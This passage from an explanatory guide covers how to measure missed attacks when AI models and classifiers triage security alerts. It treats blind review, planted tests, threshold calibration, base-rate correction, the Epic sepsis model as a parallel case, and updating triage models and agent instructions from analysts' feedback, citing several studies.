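It is also unclear how many verdicts the 0.3% disagreement rate covers. According to the announcement, the software closed 64% of the 138,475 alerts, which would be about 88,600. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* reports 8,047 closures and calls them 64% of all verdicts, which implies a total of about 12,600. The 1,875 alerts that the software escalated are also 15% of that smaller total, which matches the share given in the announcement. The disagreement rate could therefore mean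 about 415 alerts or about 38.

A buyer could ask the vendor to report separately on the alerts the software closes, using a random sample that analysts judged without seeing its verdict. The manual recommends regular reviews of alerts marked as false positives, but it also advises analysts to give priority to those marked as true positives or inconclusive, and a busy team may never get to the rest.

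### An experiment with known attacks

A simulation avoids the problem of missing labels because the researcher knows where every attack is. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company with 200 employees and injected 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembled them. Detectors combined suspicious events into alerts. A language model then received each alert with some of the events behind it, and closed the alerts it judged benign with a stated confidence of at least 0.7.

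Canale ran the test with two of Google's models. The smaller one, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, cut false positives from 32.7 a day to 2.7, and Gemini 4 cut them to 3.3. But of 59 alerts that showed the models part of an attack, flash-lite closed 31 and Gemini 4 closed 21. One attack can raise several alerts, so Canale also counted the attacks for which a model closed every alert. Of the 39 attacks the detectors had found, this happened to 17 with flash-lite and 12 with Gemini 4.

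To the analysts, the queue would have seemed better. Its precision rose from 57% to 88% with either model, while recall fell from 53% to 30% with flash-lite and to 37% with Gemini 4. Developers who had only the analysts' verdicts would probably have considered the change a success.

Running the model again would not have exposed these errors, because it gave identical verdicts on all 169 alerts in Canale's repeat run. In the benchmark by Tsegai and colleagues, asking a model to review its own decisions added more errors than it fixed. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

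Canale had more success limiting which alerts the model could close. Flash-lite closed 17 of the 59 attack alerts instead of 31 when it could close only alerts that the detectors had scored as less risky, and only with a stated confidence of at least 0.9. However, false positives rose to 7.3 a day. A fuller design, which had better detectors and sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, left 25 of 127 detected attacks for Gemini 4 to decide. It missed none of them in three simulations but missed four attacks in three new ones.

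These figures do not predict how often a model will close attacks in a real SOC. The simulated company suffered about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real organisation of its size. Canale also warns that the results depend on the model version and the prompts.

### Blind random review

A blind review needs to mix some escalated alerts in with the closed ones, as well as hide the verdicts. If reviewers know that every alert they see was closed, they will expect each one to be benign.

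Reviewers also make mistakes, and when attacks are rare, their false alarms can outnumber the real attacks they find. The control group in Microsoft's trial wrongly judged 35% of the correctly cleared emails to be malicious. At that rate, reviewers of the 100 closures in the worked example would report about 34 harmless alerts as attacks, in addition to the two real ones. Without a second check, the team would greatly overestimate how many attacks the triage model misses. Bono's payment scheme rewarded suspicion and speed, so careful reviewers may do better, but someone with more time or expertise should still confirm each apparent miss before it counts. Bono relied on expert graders and security researchers to establish which of his emails were malicious.

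A team can review a larger share of the closed alerts that scored just below the threshold. If the scores are informative, this will turn up more missed attacks than a simple random sample of the same size. Suppose 100 of the 900 closed alerts scored just below the threshold. Reviewers could examine 50 of these and 50 of the remaining 800. To estimate the total number of missed attacks, they would count each attack found in the first group as two and each one in the second as 16. The drawback is that a single attack found in the second group adds 16 to the estimate.

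### Planted attacks and threat image projection

Airports have long planted test cases in ordinary work. Security officers look at X-ray images of bags and almost never see a real bomb. Threat image projection inserts a pre-recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The officer has to respond as if it were real and then gets feedback. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how airports also use officers' scores to monitor them. At many airports under EU rules, officers who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they can return to screening.

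People miss more targets when targets are rare, which is a reason to plant false threats among the real ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. But planted targets may not solve this problem. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to a search task, including adding more common targets and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved the detection of rare ones, and they also increased false alarms. In the breast-screening paper's own experiment, inserting test cases with known answers did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images.

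Projected images are easier to justify as a way to measure detection, but only if they look real. At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, officers detected 88% of them. But 51 officers rated a sample of 600 and found that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common when threats were projected onto loose items in a tray (65%) than onto bags (8%). An officer who learns to spot the flaws can score well without getting any better at finding weapons. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate among baggage screeners as high as 95%. That figure comes from other screeners and a different test, so it isn't directly comparable with the 88% detection rate, but it is a reason not to treat a good projection score as a measure of security.

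The results also have to reach someone who can act on them. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 2016 that some airports had not reported their officers' results on such tests over fiscal years 2009 to 2014, although the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) required it. TSA officials said they did not systematically analyse test results for national trends. GAO recommended complete reporting and national analysis, and the TSA agreed. GAO has since recorded the first recommendation as implemented.

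In a SOC, a red team can serve the same purpose as the projected image by running a harmless version of an attack on the live network. Because the team knows what it did and when, it can check whether a detector raised an alert, whether the triage model passed it on and whether an analyst recognised the attack. The team should mark the resulting tickets, or the next export will include them as real attacks.

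Planted attacks test the system only on the kinds of attack that someone thought to plant. In Canale's simulation, the full system detected 88% of attacks of the types that existed when he tuned its rules, but only 17% of attacks of types he wrote afterwards. A red team that keeps repeating familiar attacks would measure a detection rate close to the 88%. The test would be harder and more informative if people who did not write the detection rules chose the attacks.

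### Reviews after an incident

Organisations discover some missed attacks when an outsider warns them or the damage becomes obvious. An incident review can then trace the attack through the records to find where the SOC missed it. The relevant events may never have reached the logs, no detector may have matched them, or a model or an analyst may have closed the alert.

The right fix depends on whether an attack never raised an alert or the classifier closed its alerts. Of 73 attacks in Canale's triage experiment, 34 never raised an alert, and Gemini 4 closed every alert for another 12. A blind review of closures could have found the 12 but none of the 34, which needed better detectors. One gap in his detectors was large data thefts that showed up in only one log. Canale then added a check that compared the volume of data with what was normal for that user, database table and hour of the day.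 With this check, the system found 29 of 39 such thefts with no extra false positives.

Canale points out that he wrote this targeted fix after seeing the failures, so it may work less well on new cases. Incident reviews in a SOC have the same weakness. A team can learn from them in detail why particular attacks were missed, but cannot use them to calculate a miss rate, because undiscovered attacks are not among the incidents. Reviews also over-represent noisy attackers, such as the intruder at the supercomputing centre. An attacker who had downloaded the same files without then scanning other machines might never have prompted a review.

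## Setting thresholds and calibrating scores

Some of the attacks that a classifier misses score just below its threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but also produce more false alarms. To set the threshold well, a team needs to know how likely an event with a given score is to be malicious, how much harm each kind of error does, and how many alerts its analysts can investigate. Developers and operators usually each know only part of this.

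### What a score means

Many classifiers give each event a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. The scores are well calibrated if they match how often events turn out to be malicious. For example, about 80% of events that score about 0.80 should be malicious.

A developer can use a reliability diagram to check whether a classifier's scores are calibrated. The developer groups labelled events with similar scores and plots one point per group, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the share that was malicious on the vertical axis. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the scores are too high.

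Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to a single number, the average gap between score and outcome, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |sₖ − mₖ|

Here group *k* contains *nₖ* of the *N* events, *sₖ* is its average score and *mₖ* is the share that was malicious. For 1,000 events in three groups, the calculation might look like this:

| Average score | Events | Malicious | Share malicious | Gap | Gap × share of events |
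|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 800 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.032 |
| 0.40 | 150 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.030 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.015 |

The ECE is 0.077. The top group has the largest gap but adds the least to the total, because it contains so few events. Analysts spend most of their time on high-scoring events, so an operator should ask for the diagram as well as the ECE.

Calibration is separate from how well a classifier ranks events. Developers often measure ranking by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious event scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Halving every score from a well-calibrated classifier would leave its AUC unchanged but ruin its calibration. A developer can often repair calibration without retraining by fitting a curve that converts raw scores into observed frequencies.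 The curve and the diagram also need labels for events that raised no alert.

### The cheapest threshold

Suppose an event has a probability *p* of being malicious. Investigating it wastes an analyst's time if it is benign, at a cost of C_FP. Closing it does damage if it is malicious, at a cost of C_FN. If correct decisions cost nothing, escalating the event costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, and closing it costs p × C_FN. Escalating is cheaper when

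(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a wasted investigation, the threshold is 1/(1 + 10), or about 0.09. A threshold of 0.50 minimises cost only if the two errors are equally expensive. The base rate does not appear in the calculation because a calibrated probability already reflects it. If the scores are not calibrated, the calculation gives the wrong threshold.

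Investigating a real attack takes time too, so a correct decision to investigate also involves some loss. If every investigation counts as a loss of one unit and every missed attack as a loss of ten, the threshold becomes 1/10 instead of 1/11, which hardly matters. Uncertainty about the harm from a missed attack matters much more. That harm may be trivial on a test machine and enormous on a payroll server, so a team may want different thresholds for the two.

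### Costs, staff and alert budgets

Developers usually know the distribution of scores, so they can estimate how many alerts each threshold would raise and how many attacks it would catch. Operators know more about what an error costs their organisation and how many people are on shift. Suppose a developer estimates that 100 malicious events occur each day and prepares the first four columns of this table:

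| Threshold | Alerts a day | Malicious events caught | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 10 and a false alarm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60 | 45 | 15 | 565 |
| 0.20 | 160 | 75 | 85 | 335 |
| 0.09 | 310 | 95 | 215 | 265 |

The operators supply the costs for the last column, and the best threshold by those costs is 0.09. But they have only eight analysts, who can each investigate 20 alerts a day. That gives the team an alert budget of 160 a day, so it has to use 0.20.

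A threshold of 0.20 would be the best choice if a missed attack were only four times as bad as a false alarm, because (1 − 0.20) / 0.20 = 4. If the organisation accepts this threshold, it is treating misses as less than half as bad as its operators believe they are. A manager can also see from the table that investigating another 150 alerts a day would catch 20 more malicious events. Working this out requires information from both the developer and the operators.

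The workload varies from day to day under a fixed threshold. A fixed budget keeps it steady, but the cut-off rises on busy days, so analysts may close an alert they would have investigated the day before. This is most dangerous when an attack produces the extra alerts, as at the supercomputing centre.

### When the base rate changes

A score that is calibrated in one organisation may be far too high in another. If a developer calibrates a classifier on data in which 1% of cases are malicious, and a customer uses it where only 0.1% are, a score of 0.80 is likely to overstate the probability that a case is malicious.

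The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability that a case is malicious divided by the probability that it is not. In the developer's data, the odds before anyone looks at a case are 1 to 99. A score of 0.80 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, so the evidence in the case multiplied the odds by 396. The customer starts from odds of 1 to 999, and multiplying these by 396 gives about 0.40 to 1, a probability of about 28%.

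In general, if b₁ is the base rate in the developer's data and b₂ the customer's,

corrected odds = original odds × [b₂ / (1 − b₂)] / [b₁ / (1 − b₁)].

The correction also changes where the customer should set the threshold. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the customer should investigate cases with a corrected probability above 0.09, which corresponds to an original score of about 0.50. If the customer applied the 0.09 threshold to the uncorrected scores, analysts would investigate cases with as little as a 1% chance of being malicious.

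The correction assumes that the customer's malicious cases resemble the developer's malicious cases, that its benign cases resemble the developer's benign cases, and that only the proportions of the two may differ. A customer violates this assumption if its nightly backups look like data theft or if it faces different attackers.

A customer with enough labels can test the assumption. If it holds, any threshold on the uncorrected score will have the same recall and false positive rate in both places. If either figure differs substantially, the classifier needs local recalibration or retraining. The customer also needs its own base rate, which it can only estimate by checking cases the classifier did not flag.

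### Two tests of triage rules

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, tested the cost formula on UNSW-NB15, a public set of labelled network traffic that stood in for an alert queue. They trained two classifiers, a logistic regression and a random forest, and applied three rules to the scores of each. The first rule escalated alerts with raw scores of at least 0.5. The second used a threshold of 0.7, to imitate analysts who trust only high scores. The third, which they proposed, calibrated the scores and then used a threshold of 0.09, assuming that a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm.

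| Classifier | Rule | Missed attacks | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Raw score, 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Raw score, 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Calibrated, 0.09 | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Raw score, 0.5 | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Raw score, 0.7 | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
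| Random forest | Calibrated, 0.09 | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The proposed rule led to much lower losses for both classifiers, and Chowdhury and Tanvir report that it remained the best when a miss was counted as five to 20 times as bad as a false alarm. But the rule changed both the calibration and the threshold, and without a test of raw scores at 0.09, it is unclear how much calibration contributed. As a safeguard, the rule also escalated any alert with a calibrated score between 0.45 and 0.55, but this could not have affected the results because it already escalated everything above 0.09.

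No analysts took part, although Chowdhury and Tanvir propose a study with 40 people. The cost measure also leaves out staffing. With the random forest, the proposed rule escalated about 33,000 more alerts than the 0.5 threshold, including the attacks it newly caught. A team with a fixed alert budget might not have been able to read them.

A SOC can limit the share of escalated alerts that turn out to be benign (1 minus precision) instead of putting a price on missed attacks. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) set this limit at 10% and tested three models trained on 559,792 earlier events. They used 74,909 production alerts from an Indonesian telecommunications company, about half of which analysts had judged to be threats.

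One model learned which alerts to escalate through reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good decisions. An Isolation Forest flagged alerts with unusual characteristics. An autoencoder learned what benign alerts look like and flagged alerts that differed from them. Many alerts had identical characteristics, so Ghifiardi and Rachman sorted them into 503 groups and evaluated each model mainly on the 32 groups it ranked highest. All three models met the limit, with benign shares of 0% for reinforcement learning, 0.7% for the autoencoder and 4.1% for the Isolation Forest.

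Analysts could still receive benign alerts despite the 0% figure. For a separate test with analysts, Ghifiardi and Rachman drew 3,027 alerts from the reinforcement-learning model's top 32 groups, leaving out any already in another test queue. Only 43.3% of these were threats, according to the recorded verdicts. That is hard to reconcile with the 0%, and a SOC should ask for the benign share of individual alerts before relying on a limit of this kind.

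The results also depended heavily on one input, the category that the SIEM had assigned to each alert. This category alone predicted the analysts' verdicts almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.995. Without it, the benign share rose to 88% for the Isolation Forest and 87% for the autoencoder. Ghifiardi and Rachman confirmed that their own code derived the input from fixed rules, but warned that past verdicts may have influenced the SIEM's categories.

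The same two models then ran, without retraining, on 237,783 events from a government health agency that used a different SIEM. Some of the models' inputs had no exact equivalent in the agency's data. Threats made up 61% of the alerts selected by one model and 63% of those selected by the other, which is worse than the 66% expected from picking alerts at random.

A model that keeps to the limit on benign escalations may still miss most attacks. When the Isolation Forest selected 10,487 individual alerts, 96% of them were threats, but these were only about a quarter of the threats in the data. In the staffing example above, even a threshold of 0.50 would break a 10% limit, because 15 of its 60 alerts are false alarms. Meeting the limit would probably require a higher threshold, which would miss more than 55 of the 100 malicious events. A team that limits benign escalations should therefore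 also set a minimum for recall.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have had a long public disagreement over a widely used score for sepsis risk. Sepsis is a dangerous response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released the model that produces the score. Every 15 minutes, the model rates each hospital patient's risk from 0 to 100, and the software alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital has chosen. Epic is the developer, and the doctors and nurses who receive the alerts are the operators.

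Epic built its sepsis model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts for 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

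Epic and the University of Michigan team had measured different things. As Singh explains in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore trained to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong but its definition was of little clinical use. A model can score well on that definition even if it alerts doctors only after they have ordered antibiotics, when the alert no longer helps them.

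The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with multiple conditions and more cancer patients. The odds correction alone would not solve this, because the hospitals differed in the kinds of patients they treated as well as in their base rates.

Epic released a redesigned sepsis model in 2022. Hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients, and Epic trained it using Sepsis-3, a clinical definition common in research. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the model on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). To compare the health systems, they found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis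 cases in each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

This time the developer's figures broadly held up, probably in part because Epic and the researchers now used the same definition of sepsis. The new model beat the old one at every site, but no single threshold would have suited all four health systems. The score of 25 that Epic recommends for initial evaluation would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan. At Emory it would have caught more than 60%, but with extra alerts.

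All four sites had tuned the model before using it, so the study cannot show how much the tuning helped. The alerts were live, so they may have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. This could have made the model look more accurate, although recorded sepsis rates did not change noticeably after it was introduced. Like an analyst's verdicts, the labels cover only cases that someone acted on, because the definition of sepsis excludes patients who never received cultures and antibiotics. The researchers also had to exclude up to 30% of sepsis cases at a site because the patients became ill in the first hour, before the blood count required by the model was available.

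Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained the new model on local data at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts and tested it on 198,494 encounters. Staff could not see the scores during testing, so the alerts could not influence treatment. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under a definition used for hospital quality reports and 0.85 under one used for public health surveillance. A hospital that compares two vendors' figures should first check that both use the same definition of sepsis.

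Dutta and colleagues state that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. They measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05 under the Sepsis-3 definition and up to 0.07 under the others. Only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis under Sepsis-3, so a program that gave every patient a risk of zero would have a lower ECE, 0.029. The model still ranked patients well. A threshold of 9 gave the best balance between recall and false alarms, catching 82% of cases with a precision of 11%. So a hospital can use the score without treating it as a probability, but it has to find its own threshold.

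### Thresholds that operators change informally

Operators who get too many alerts may mute a source, ignore low-scoring alerts or close a whole page of alerts at once instead of waiting for a developer to raise the threshold. The official threshold then stays the same, but operators review fewer alerts.

Suppose a well-calibrated classifier with a threshold of 0.03 raises 200 alerts a day, including 18 of the day's 20 attacks. The analysts have time for only 80 alerts, so they close the 120 that score below 0.08 as false positives without opening them. Six of those 120 are attacks. The developer's tests show 90% recall, but the team finds only 12 of the 20 attacks, or 60%.

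The tickets also give the developer the wrong precision. They show 12 of 200 alerts, or 6%, as malicious, when the real figure was 9%. They show no attacks among the 120 low-scoring alerts, where the classifier had correctly predicted about six. A developer who trusted these labels would think the classifier was overconfident and might lower the scores or raise the threshold. Either change would make the analysts' shortcut permanent, and nobody would know that it missed six attacks a day.

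The same official threshold could also produce very different results depending on which analyst is on shift. In the telecommunications study, three analysts from the company reviewed the same 2,000 alerts without seeing any model scores. One escalated 17% of them, another 24% and the third 62%, and they agreed with each other no more often than by chance. Ghifiardi and Rachman had removed other information too, so analysts may differ less in their normal work.

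Unlike raising a threshold, muting silences every alert from a source for a time, whatever the score. The evidence here comes from hospitals. Wong and colleagues simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, which greatly reduced the number of alerts but left their precision low. They recommend muting as part of managing the workload.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), tested Epic's new model, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospital stays. When the researchers judged the model by its highest score for each patient, the AUC was 0.86. When they judged each hourly score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, which is closer to what staff experience, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated muting alerts for eight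 hours, it fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues think that early false alarms silenced the alerts that would have come just before the patient developed sepsis.

This was a simulation at one regional hospital group, and a locally tuned model might have done better. But a SOC could have the same problem. If an analyst mutes a server's alerts for the night after a false alarm, an attacker who breaks in two hours later will not set off an alert.

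A developer needs to know what operators did with each alert to measure the threshold they use in practice. The ticketing system can record whether anyone opened an alert, whether an analyst closed it in bulk, and when a mute began and ended. The developer should leave unread alerts out of the training labels and count any attacks among them as missed. If analysts regularly close all alerts scoring below 0.08, the team can make that the official threshold and tell the manager who decides how many analysts to hire that it misses an estimated six attacks a day.

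## Updating a model from analysts' feedback

Once a developer knows which alerts analysts actually read, the developer can use the analysts' verdicts on those alerts to update the model. The developer chooses cases for review, collects labels, changes the model, tests it on later data and releases it gradually, keeping the old version in case the new one does worse. A mistake at any of these steps can carry over into every later version.

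### One update cycle

Analysts label the alerts they investigate anyway, but someone has to decide which other alerts they should spend time on. In active learning, the model selects the cases whose labels should improve it most, often those where its predictions are least certain. Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues described an early security system of this kind in *AI²* (2016). The system asked an analyst to label the events it ranked as most unusual, then trained a classifier on those labels. The classifier then helped to select the next events for the analyst to label.

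If the model is confident but wrong about an alert, active learning is unlikely to select it for review. A team with time for 200 extra reviews a month might therefore review 100 uncertain alerts and 100 closed alerts chosen at random, which it also needs to estimate recall.

After retraining the classifier or, for a language-model agent, rewriting its instructions, the developer needs to test the new version on alerts that arrived after the ones used for the update. If the developer splits the data at random, attacks from the same wave will end up in both the training and test sets, making the test too easy. Ndichu and colleagues recommend splitting alert data by date and reporting how performance declines over time.

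If the new version tests well enough, the team can run it in the background, where it records decisions but doesn't act on them. The software company Elastic leaves automatic closing of alerts off by default in its triage product, and suggests that customers start with notes and tags and compare the results with their analysts' decisions. A team could then let the new version close one low-risk type of alert, and add other types if random checks find few mistakes.

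Before releasing an updated model, the team should decide what results would make it return to the old one, for example more than two confirmed attacks in a weekly sample of 100 closed alerts. If the system also stores recent verdicts or exceptions, the team has to restore those along with the old model. It also has to reopen the alerts that the faulty version closed, since the old model will not process them again.

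### Drift and late labels

Drift is a change over time in attacks or normal behaviour that makes a model less accurate. Attackers may adopt a new method, or a company may move its backups to a cloud service, which changes its normal traffic. The SOC's standard for what to escalate can also shift.

Retraining more often removes only part of the delay. Suppose attackers adopt a new method on 1 March. Investigators need two weeks to confirm the first cases, the next monthly retraining is on 1 April, and testing and release take another ten days. The model will not handle the new method properly until 11 April, 41 days after it appeared. Retraining every night would save 17 of those days, but confirming cases, testing and release would still take the other 24.

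Benign labels can also arrive sooner than malicious ones. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes how this happens at Sophos, whose analysts triage alerts for many customers. If an analyst does not add an alert to an investigation, it gets a benign label immediately. Alerts under investigation generally get a label only after the team has dealt with the incident. In the first days of a new kind of attack, most of its available labels may therefore come from analysts who mistook it for something harmless. A developer who retrains the model then would teach it the same mistake.

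### Feedback that takes effect before retraining

AACT, a system that Turcotte and colleagues built at Sophos, takes analysts' decisions into account within five minutes. For each new alert, a classifier estimates the probability that an analyst would investigate it, and AACT closes the alert if the probability is too low. The classifier uses a few facts about the alert and the rates at which analysts investigated similar alerts over the past day, week and month. Alerts count as similar if they are of the same type or concern the same user, machine or other entity at the same customer. Each decision by an analyst updates these rates, while the classifier stays the same until the next retraining.

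Turcotte and colleagues first tested AACT on six months of recorded alerts. They removed the 728,834 alerts that an earlier version of AACT had closed, which left 474,034. AACT could close 34% of these while missing 1.5% of the alerts that analysts had chosen to investigate.

They also compared AACT with other methods on public alerts from simulated company networks. To imitate a working SOC, they gave AACT each label between one and 16 minutes after the alert, a range that covers about 90% of triage times at Sophos. AACT caught 91% of the malicious alerts. DeepCASE, an earlier system that groups similar sequences of alerts for an analyst to label, caught 67%, but this counts malicious alerts it did not classify as missed. Excluding all unclassified alerts, it caught 93%. A baseline that used only the past share of malicious alerts of each type caught 88%, so on this dataset most of AACT's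 success came from how analysts had treated earlier alerts of the same type.

AACT then ran in Sophos's live SOC for six months, where it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Its estimated false-negative rate was 1.36%, based on a sample of alerts that AACT would have closed but sent to analysts instead. Turcotte and colleagues estimated that it wrongly closed fewer than one alert per customer per week. In all but two cases, the incident behind a missed alert had also raised other alerts that AACT handled correctly. Analysts' labelling mistakes caused both exceptions.

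The sample behind the 1.36% figure represented each type of alert equally, so the figure describes all closures only if the team corrected for how common each type was. Sophos also shows analysts AACT's score beside each alert. Unless Sophos hid the score for the sampled alerts, analysts may have been inclined to agree with it, as in Microsoft's phishing trial.

Another approach, learning to defer, uses feedback to better choose which alerts people see. One model makes a decision, and a second model either accepts it or passes the alert to an analyst. Developers usually train the second model only once. In *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025), the second model keeps learning from the analyst's answers.

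The first model in their system rates an alert's severity, from normal to critical. The second earns nine points for deferring a critical alert whose rating was wrong, but only one if the alert is normal. It loses five points for deferring an alert whose rating was right. If it does not defer, it scores zero, because nobody checks whether the rating was right. Leaving aside the effect on later decisions, deferring a critical alert therefore gains points on average when the chance of a wrong rating is above 5/14, or about 36%.

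Jalalvand and colleagues simulated 12 weeks of work with about 400 alerts an hour and one analyst, who had 48 minutes of each hour for reviews. They compared the new system with the first model alone and with a fixed rule that deferred an alert unless at least three of four classifiers agreed. On UNSW-NB15, the public dataset that Chowdhury and Tanvir also used, the fixed rule gave the wrong severity to 1,154 critical alerts, and the new system to 197. Over the simulation, the new system cut the alerts it sent to the analyst from 16 to 10 an hour.

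On CICIDS2017, another public dataset of network traffic, the new system correctly rated every critical alert it processed, but it processed only 63% of them before the analyst's time ran out. The rest kept the first model's rating, so accuracy across all critical alerts was roughly 86%, compared with 62% for the first model alone. Both tests used the datasets' own labels in place of a real analyst's answers, so the feedback was always correct.

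### Revising an agent's instructions

REFINE, the system that turns analysts' habits into instructions for a language-model agent, changes in larger steps. It tries the current instructions on small batches of past alerts, giving priority to threats the agent missed and then to false alarms. A language model revises the instructions up to three times for each batch, based on the agent's reasoning and on feedback about what went wrong and why. REFINE releases only a version that catches every threat in a set of 100 past alerts. If no version does, people triage the alerts.

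Chen and colleagues tested this on recorded alerts of four types from one company's SOC. For each type, they used 100 earlier alerts to develop the instructions and 150 later ones to test them. They compared REFINE with an agent without such instructions and with two general methods for improving an agent's instructions. One of these, ACE, keeps adding rules to a list.

| Type of alert | Threats among the later alerts | Recall, ACE | Recall, REFINE | Accuracy, ACE | Accuracy, REFINE |
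|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 66 | 84% | 100% | 72% | 63% |
| Suspicious program | 60 | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Password-hash theft | 19 | 92% | 100% | 82% | 54% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 98% |

The results for suspicious programs show why the later test is necessary. With REFINE's instructions, the agent caught all 40 threats in the earlier set but missed about 12 of the 60 later ones. For password-hash theft, it caught every later threat, but its accuracy fell from 91% to 54%, about the same as without instructions. It also caught all five threats involving contact with an attacker's server, but this is weak evidence, since an agent that catches only half of such threats would sometimes catch all five.

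Chen and colleagues also propose that REFINE respond to drift by starting a new revision if a random check finds a wrongly closed threat, or if accuracy drops significantly. Each revision would use only the latest alerts, so that the agent would not be held to an outdated standard by old verdicts. However, 100 recent alerts may not include a rare attack, so new instructions could pass the test even if the agent no longer recognised that attack.

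| System | What analysts supply | What changes, and how soon | Where it was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI² | Labels for unusual events | The classifier, at the next retraining | Recorded logs |
| AACT (Turcotte and colleagues) | Their ordinary triage decisions | Rates for similar alerts, within five minutes; the classifier, at the next retraining | A live SOC, recorded alerts and public data |
| Learning to defer (Jalalvand and colleagues) | The severity of alerts passed to them | The choice of alerts to pass on, during operation | Public data with a simulated analyst |
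| REFINE (Chen and colleagues) | Their ordinary decisions to dismiss or escalate | The agent's instructions, after each revision and test | Recorded alerts from one SOC |

A system that learns faster also picks up mistakes faster. At Sophos, customers report most mislabelled alerts, and analysts usually correct the labels before the next retraining. Until they do, AACT's rates include the wrong verdicts.

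### Why a reason teaches more than a verdict

If an analyst tells a developer only that an alert was malicious, the developer knows that the system made a mistake but not at which step. By also giving a reason, the analyst can identify the step, which may have failed on many other alerts.

In the benchmark by Tsegai and colleagues, the investigation records of the five common agent designs showed that the agents often treated an empty search as a reason to close an alert. A developer who saw only the verdicts might have concluded just that the agents should escalate more. The agents also ran about as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one, although a closed alert may never get another look. Four of the five designs found fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one.

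Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to design a new system. One agent decides what evidence to look for and proposes a decision, and another carries out the searches. A third, working separately, challenges the proposal if the evidence contradicts it or if something is missing. A judge then requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it, and can ask for another round of searches. This design had a false-negative rate of 3.1% on the replayed public data, compared with 40.4% for the best of the other five. The judge corrected 31 wrong proposals without overturning a correct one.

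Researchers found the cause here by studying the agents' searches. They did not test whether an agent improves more from reasons than from verdicts, but an analyst could give a similar correction, such as "you only searched this server; check the other machines that this account used before closing". Unlike a corrected verdict, this advice also applies to other types of alert, whether a developer or an analyst adds it to the agent's instructions.

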